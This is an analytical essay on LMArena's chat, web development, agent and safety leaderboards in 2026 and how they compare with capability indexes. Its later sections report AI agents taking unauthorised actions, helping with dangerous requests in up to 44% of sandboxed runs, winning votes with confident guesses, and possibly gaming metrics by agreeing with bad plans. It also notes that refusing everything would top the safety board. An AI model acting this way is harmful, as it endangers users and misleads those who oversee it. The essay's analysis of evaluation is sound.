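### When most prompts can't separate two models

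Even a large difference in ability can disappear from the ratings if people rarely ask questions that reveal it. If someone asks for a birthday message, two strong models will probably both do well, and the vote will depend on taste.

Suppose one model wins 90% of battles on prompts where a difference in ability shows, and 50% on all others. If a share s of prompts shows the difference, its overall win rate is

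P = 0.9 × s + 0.5 × (1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.4 × s

and its lead in points is 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)).

| Prompts that show the difference | Overall win rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 382 points |
| 50% | 70% | 147 points |
| 20% | 58% | 56 points |
| 5% | 52% | 14 points |
| 2.5% | 51% | 7 points |

Every row compares the same two models. The better one is always 382 points ahead on the prompts that matter, but its leaderboard lead can range from 382 points to almost zero. Ties and evenly split votes in the other battles have the same effect, because two ties count the same as one win and one loss.

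As models improve, more of them can handle ordinary requests well, so s, the share of prompts on which two models differ, should fall unless people start asking harder questions. A 51-point lead like GPT-4 Turbo's would require a difference on about 18% of prompts, while Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead would require one on only 2.5%. These percentages assume that the better model wins 90% of the time when the two differ, a rate nobody has measured.

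LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives an example, using style-controlled ratings from 1 December 2025. xAI's Grok 4.1 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on general prompts, with 1,465 points to 1,460, but Claude Opus 4.5 was far ahead in the Arena's expert category, with 1,545 to 1,440.

A 105-point lead corresponds to winning about 65% of expert battles. But expert prompts make up only 5.5% of the total, so the lead adds less than 6 points to Opus's overall rating compared with Grok's. Grok would finish 5 points ahead overall by winning just under 52% of the remaining battles. Someone who looked only at the overall ratings could miss Opus's large lead on expert prompts.

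This pair is an extreme case, because Opus 4.5 gained more on expert prompts than any other model in the analysis. More typically, models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points, while those that don't lost a median of 9. Experts may also have different tastes from other users, so some of the 105 points may not reflect a difference in ability.

Prompts seem to have become harder. LMArena classed 37% as hard in mid-2025, substantially more than in earlier data. Part of that increase probably came from a change in the AI model used to classify them. The new model identified 60% of the hard prompts in a test set, up from 49% for the old one. Allowing for false alarms, this change alone would raise the measured share by about a fifth. Harder prompts should make leads larger, so this explanation works only if models improved faster than prompts became harder.

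Scores from 2026 suggest that Arena ratings rose slowly even though models were still becoming more capable. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, compared with 155.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. That 5.4-point gain is larger than the 3.4 points between o1 and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Arena, however, Fable 5 was only 1 point above Opus 4.6 in November. The margins of error on the index overlap, so the difference in ability is uncertain.

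Ties would provide a more direct test. Tang and colleagues found that ties are more common on easy prompts, so if ordinary prompts no longer separate the best models, battles between those models should end in ties more often than they used to. The overall figure of 30–40% doesn't help, because it mixes strong and weak models. LMArena's data from mid-2025 include every tie and "both are bad" vote, but its analysis doesn't report how common they were. A monthly count of ties in battles among the top five models since 2023 would show whether they had increased. The count would have to exclude the direct-chat votes added in 2026, which contain no ties.

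### Weighing the explanations

The evidence best supports the simplest explanation of GPT-4 Turbo's jump, which is that OpenAI had few rivals and nobody overtook GPT-4 for almost eight months, so all the progress appeared at once. Most later leaders spent only a short time at the top, on both the Arena and Epoch AI's index, which explains why typical jumps became smaller even while ratings were rising faster. A gap in ability explains why GPT-4 stayed ahead for so long, and it probably explains much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's jump, but little of GPT-4 Turbo's.

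Lambert was probably right that training for voters matters, but GPT-4 Turbo's jump may have been large because OpenAI had done more of this training than its rivals. We can't tell how much of the later narrowing came from rivals copying that training and how much came from their models catching up in ability. In either case, a company could gain 75 points in six months and still lose first place the next day. Comparing the companies' models on tests with checkable answers helps separate the two causes, but a model can also improve at conversation in ways those tests don't measure.

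The slow rise in ratings during 2026 has two plausible causes, which are hard to separate. Ordinary prompts may no longer reveal differences between the best models, or developers may have used up most of the gains available from tuning. The expert ratings favour the first, since they show that the overall score can hide large differences. If the second were the main cause, leads on expert prompts should have shrunk along with the overall leads. The Arena's historical dataset includes its categories, so researchers could check this for the period since the expert leaderboard began in November 2025. To measure the effect of tuning, they would also need developers to submit untuned versions of their models.

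## The November 2026 leaderboard compared with tests of ability

On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. That same month, Fable 5.2 came first on two indexes that combine scores from tests whose answers can be checked. Both rankings can be right, because the Arena measures which responses voters prefer, while the indexes measure how well models do on the tests.

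### What validity means

A score is valid if it reflects what people take it to measure, which a precise score may not do. A pupil may get the same mark on a spelling test every week, and that mark may still be a poor guide to how well the pupil writes. The Arena's confidence intervals describe precision, so a narrow interval doesn't make a rating valid.

The Arena presents its text leaderboard as an answer to the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Votes are direct evidence of this, although voters may differ from other users and some votes may be careless or dishonest. Many readers also use the ranking to judge which model is the most capable, meaning which can do the hardest tasks correctly. Votes are indirect evidence of that, so we need other tests to check them.

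In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) consider a benchmark valid only as long as its scores correlate with the ability it was designed to detect.

### Three rankings from the same month

Epoch AI's index works rather like the Bradley–Terry model, with benchmarks in place of opponents. In outline, Epoch AI assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

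where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores rise with ability. It estimates all three from the whole collection of results, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out Elo-style leaderboards such as the Arena's. The two rankings are therefore based on separate data.

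Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The other index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, combines nine evaluations. On 17 November, Fable 5.2 ranked first and the new GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

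The next table compares these results with the Arena's. The margins of error come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. A dash means the sources used here give no score.

| Model | Arena rank | Arena rating | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1,527 ± 10 | – | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1,520 ± 5 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 1,507 ± 6 | – | 59 |
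| Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 1,504 ± 4 | 161 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 1,503 ± 3 | 156 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 1,502 ± 9 | 174 | First |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 1,502 ± 5 | 164 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Below 15 | 1,493 or less | 169 | About 57 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not listed | – | In the top two | About 62 |

GPT-6 Astra joined the text leaderboard on 11 September, according to the Arena's changelog, but the November page gave no exact rank for it. GPT-6.2 Astra may not have had enough chat votes. It entered the web development and agent leaderboards that week, but IT之家 didn't include it among the notable new text entries.

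Carbon's 25-point lead over Fable 5.2 is too large to be chance. Combining the two margins of error gives a range of about 12 to 38 points, so voters would prefer Carbon's answer 52% to 56% of the time if the answers matched in length and formatting. Carbon's 7-point gap with Argon is within the margin of error, but if the errors follow a bell curve, there is about an 89% chance that Carbon's true rating is higher.

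Fable 5.2's exact place means little, because the Anthropic models from fifth to tenth place are only 6 points apart. Another month of votes could easily move it to fifth or tenth place, but is unlikely to move it to first.

The capability scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November and can now estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues reported a 99% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance that it is more capable than Opus 5.5.

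The disagreement about first place was also recent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Carbon first on 28 October, with the best score in four of the nine evaluations. 杨's *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (2026) reports that Carbon took first place on the Arena a day later. The two leaderboards therefore had the same leader until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

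### Agreement overall, disagreement at the top

The Arena and Epoch AI's index agree fairly well over a wide range of models. The next table adds three older models, including Gemini 3 Pro, whose score comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Epoch AI's index | Arena rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 204 or 239, depending on the version |
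| GPT-5 (High) | 150 | 113 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 156 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 8 |

Up to Opus 4.6, models with higher index scores rank higher in the Arena. Above that, the relationship disappears. Fable 5.2 scored 18 points higher on the index than Opus 4.6, almost as large a gap as that between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Yet its Arena rating was one point lower, and the margins of error allow a true gain of at most about 9 points.

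Epoch AI says that when the index was launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR Time Horizon. The research group METR defines this as the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. If the relationship still held, 18 points would mean tasks about twelve times as long. Anthropic's improvements between February and November were hardly noticeable in everyday chat.

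Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, now has between 1,484 and 1,488 points, so Google gained about 40 points in a year. This suggests that the Arena's ratings haven't reached a ceiling, but they can't show how much of the gain came from tuning for voters' tastes.

### What correlations can and can't show

A high correlation across all models says little about the leaders. Singh and colleagues relied on a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and the Arena's rankings. Suppose that figure holds for a whole leaderboard, and we then look only at the top. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among the leaders is

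r(top) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the overall correlation and u is the spread of ratings at the top divided by the spread on the whole leaderboard. The top 15 models had a standard deviation of about 10 points in November 2026. If the standard deviation for all 427 was 100, u would be 0.1, and a correlation of 0.986 would fall to about 0.51. One of 0.95 would fall to 0.29.

ArenaHard's correlation is also weak evidence about ability, because its makers designed it to match voters' preferences. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) listed this as one requirement for a good benchmark. Close agreement with the Arena shows that an AI judge can predict votes on prompts like ArenaHard's, but not that voters prefer the more capable model.

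Expert judgement is a better check. The graduate students who rechecked votes for Chiang and colleagues mostly agreed with the public, but those battles matched GPT-4 Turbo with weaker models, so the difference in quality was often large. Experts and the public would probably agree less often about two current leaders, whose mistakes are harder to find.

### Two older pairs

Some older models are also out of order if we read the leaderboard as a ranking of ability. GPT-5 (High), which OpenAI released in August 2025 as its strongest model, ranks 113th, while the March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, which answers without a long period of reasoning, ranks 101st. GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 ranks 284th, seven places below the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

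The Arena's page gives only ranks for these models, but we can estimate the gaps in points. The 30th model had 1,482 points, and GPT-4 Turbo had 1,313 in December 2025, so the average gap between adjacent places is about two thirds of a point. On that estimate, GPT-5 is about 8 points behind ChatGPT-4o, and GPT-4 Turbo is about 5 points behind GPT-4o mini. Either difference could be within the margin of error.

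Even a tie in the first pair would be informative, because a much stronger model should win clearly if the rating measures ability. Long reasoning doesn't seem to have put voters off GPT-5, since GPT-5 Chat, the version made for chat, ranks even lower, at 126th. The second pair is less informative because GPT-4o mini scored only a few points below the original GPT-4 on MMLU, so it may not have been much weaker than GPT-4 Turbo.

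There is a larger reversal further up the leaderboard. GPT-5.2 (High) is 108th, 29 places below its predecessor, GPT-5.1 (High). The gap is probably nearly 20 points, which is harder to explain by chance.

### Why Fable 5.2 is only eighth in chat

The most likely explanation is the tasks users bring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, wrote that Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommended it for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. The Arena's chat ratings fit this well, since the two models are 5 points apart with a combined margin of error of about 11.

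The Arena's web development leaderboard also ranks models by votes, but the task is to build a working page or application. IT之家 listed Fable 5.2 first on that leaderboard with 1,824 points, Opus 5.5 second with 1,819, and Carbon fourth with 1,769. Fable 5.2 led Carbon by 55 points, give or take 22, so voters would prefer its work to Carbon's about 58% of the time.

Whether Carbon or Fable 5.2 ranks higher therefore depends on what people ask for. Voting can reveal Fable 5.2's strengths when the task is hard enough and the voter can try the result. This suggests that public votes can reward more than a pleasing style. The comparison is imperfect, because the people who build websites on the Arena differ from those who chat, and Fable 5.2 ran with a different reasoning setting on each leaderboard.

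### Capability tests disagree as well

Which model is most capable also depends on the subject. Lee split an earlier version of Epoch AI's scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in maths, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

In another test that November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it poor at software engineering. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they chose 206 tasks from fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and law. They considered Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. A company could reasonably choose a model based on whichever of these tests is most like its own work.

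Developers can also train for fixed tests. Epoch AI says its index may overestimate models whose developers have done this, and mentions some evidence that makers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. Combining many benchmarks makes the index harder to inflate than any one test, but a developer that prepares for most of them can still raise its score.

A test can be faulty even if nobody trains on it. Landgrebe and Smith describe OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that a strong model had repeatedly failed. In 59.4% of them, the auditors found serious flaws, including tests that rejected working solutions. Some models could also reproduce the reference solutions from memory. Bad tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so we can't correct the scores by subtracting a few points.

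In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the capability index, but it averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. An index built from tests with checkable answers can therefore miss differences that matter in practice, much as the Arena's text ratings do.

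### The case for measuring preference

LMArena, which operates the Arena, argued that understanding what people prefer is essential to evaluating systems made for people to use, and that helping developers optimise for millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". A fixed test needs an agreed answer, so it is of little use for judging a wedding speech or a difficult email. For such tasks, it is meaningful if more people prefer one model's version.

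The Arena can be more useful than the indexes for choosing a model for everyday chat. Fable 5.2 led the indexes, but it cost a median of $0.24 per task in the Arena's November figures, compared with $0.05 for Carbon, whose answers voters liked slightly more. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $0.01, and its Arena rating was only 4 points below Fable 5.2's.

Landgrebe and Smith are more critical. They think preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well models do in long tasks with real consequences. The comparison of Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 is good evidence for the point about long tasks. The point about persuasiveness goes too far, because a persuasive answer is often also clear or correct, and the Arena's ratings broadly follow ability from the oldest models to those of early 2026.

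The two sides differ mainly over whether a user can judge an answer when voting. A reader knows at once whether a poem is enjoyable, but may not learn for weeks that a legal explanation was wrong. This matters even with the strongest models. In one of Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, meaning that it guessed 59% of the time when it didn't know the answer. A confident guess can win a vote if the user doesn't know the answer either.

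### Adding difficulty and accuracy

The Arena has tried to fill these gaps in several ways. Its hard-prompt and expert categories count only votes on prompts that it classifies as hard or expert. These categories probably measure ability better because they leave out easy requests. But voters still decide which model wins, and they may miss errors. Developers also have a narrower range of requests to optimize for.

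In July 2026 the Arena launched a leaderboard that combines preference with factual accuracy, with an adjustment for text and search. This leaderboard deals more directly with confident mistakes than style control does. Its validity depends on how well the Arena can check facts. If the check misses a certain kind of error, a model will keep the votes it wins through such errors.

### Agent Arena

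Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, ranks models that carry out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or command line. It relies largely on what happens during a session, including whether the user downloads the files, expresses disapproval or asks the agent to try again, rather than on votes between two answers.

An agent's success also depends on the software around it and on any other models it calls. The Arena therefore uses a causal method to separate the effect of the main model, which chooses the tools, from the effects of the other parts, and calls the result "net improvement". In late November, Fable 5.2 led with 27.4%, give or take 3 points, and Opus 5.5 was second with 19.1%, according to IT之家. GPT-6.2 Astra was seventh with 13.9%. According to 杨, Carbon was fourth and Argon, the second-ranked model in chat, was eleventh.

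The very top of this ranking matches the capability indexes more closely, but GPT-6.2 Astra's seventh place shows that the ranking doesn't measure exactly the same thing. A very capable agent can still misunderstand what its user wants.

Choosing good signals has proved difficult. The steerability score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90%, while one that made two and fixed one would score 50%, although the second caused its user far less trouble. On 30 September the Arena began judging every turn it could, so that getting things right the first time also counts.

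It found a similar fault in a score for command-line errors, which had counted how many turns a model took to recover and so gave no credit to models that made no errors. Since 12 October the score has measured failures per command, with an AI judge deciding what counts as a failure. Many models' ranks changed as a result.

Under the old definitions, developers could have gained by training agents to recover gracefully from avoidable mistakes. The new definitions are better targets, but an agent might still get fewer complaints by agreeing with a bad plan, or more downloads by producing files that nobody needs. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it.

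Aiming for a rating can also make a model more useful. In research the Arena published in November 2026, AI agents tested applications by using them, and their judgements were used as the reward for training another model. The trained model gained 50 Arena points, which means it would win about 57% of battles against its earlier version. Because the reward depended on how the applications behaved in use, at least part of the gain probably came from software that works better.

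### The Alignment Index and the safety leaderboard

The Alignment Index tracks misbehaviour such as unauthorised actions. When it launched on 8 October 2026, it compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. Users often can't see these problems, so their votes wouldn't reflect them.

If the sessions were evenly divided, each model would have about 3,300. For a model that misbehaved in 1% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about a third of a percentage point, small enough to distinguish it from a model with a rate of 2% but not from one with 1.2%. A developer could lower its model's rate by making the model more honest and careful, or by making it ask permission at every step, which would reduce unauthorised actions but make the agent tiresome to use.

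On 3 December the Arena published a safety leaderboard that doesn't use votes. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models in a sandbox with no internet access. Other models judged whether the agents had helped. On average, the agents helped in about 15% of runs, from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

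M3.1 Flash helped at least once in five tries with 68.3% of the requests, and it helped with those in about 65% of tries on average. If it had been equally likely to help with every request, it would have helped at least once with about 95% of them, so its likelihood of helping must have varied between requests. In 29.5% of cases, an agent had already taken some action before it refused.

The safety leaderboard gives developers a reason to make their models refuse more, even though a refusal usually loses the vote on the text leaderboard. Every request on the safety leaderboard is dangerous, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. To distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything, the Arena would also have to include harmless requests that look dangerous and count how many each model refuses.
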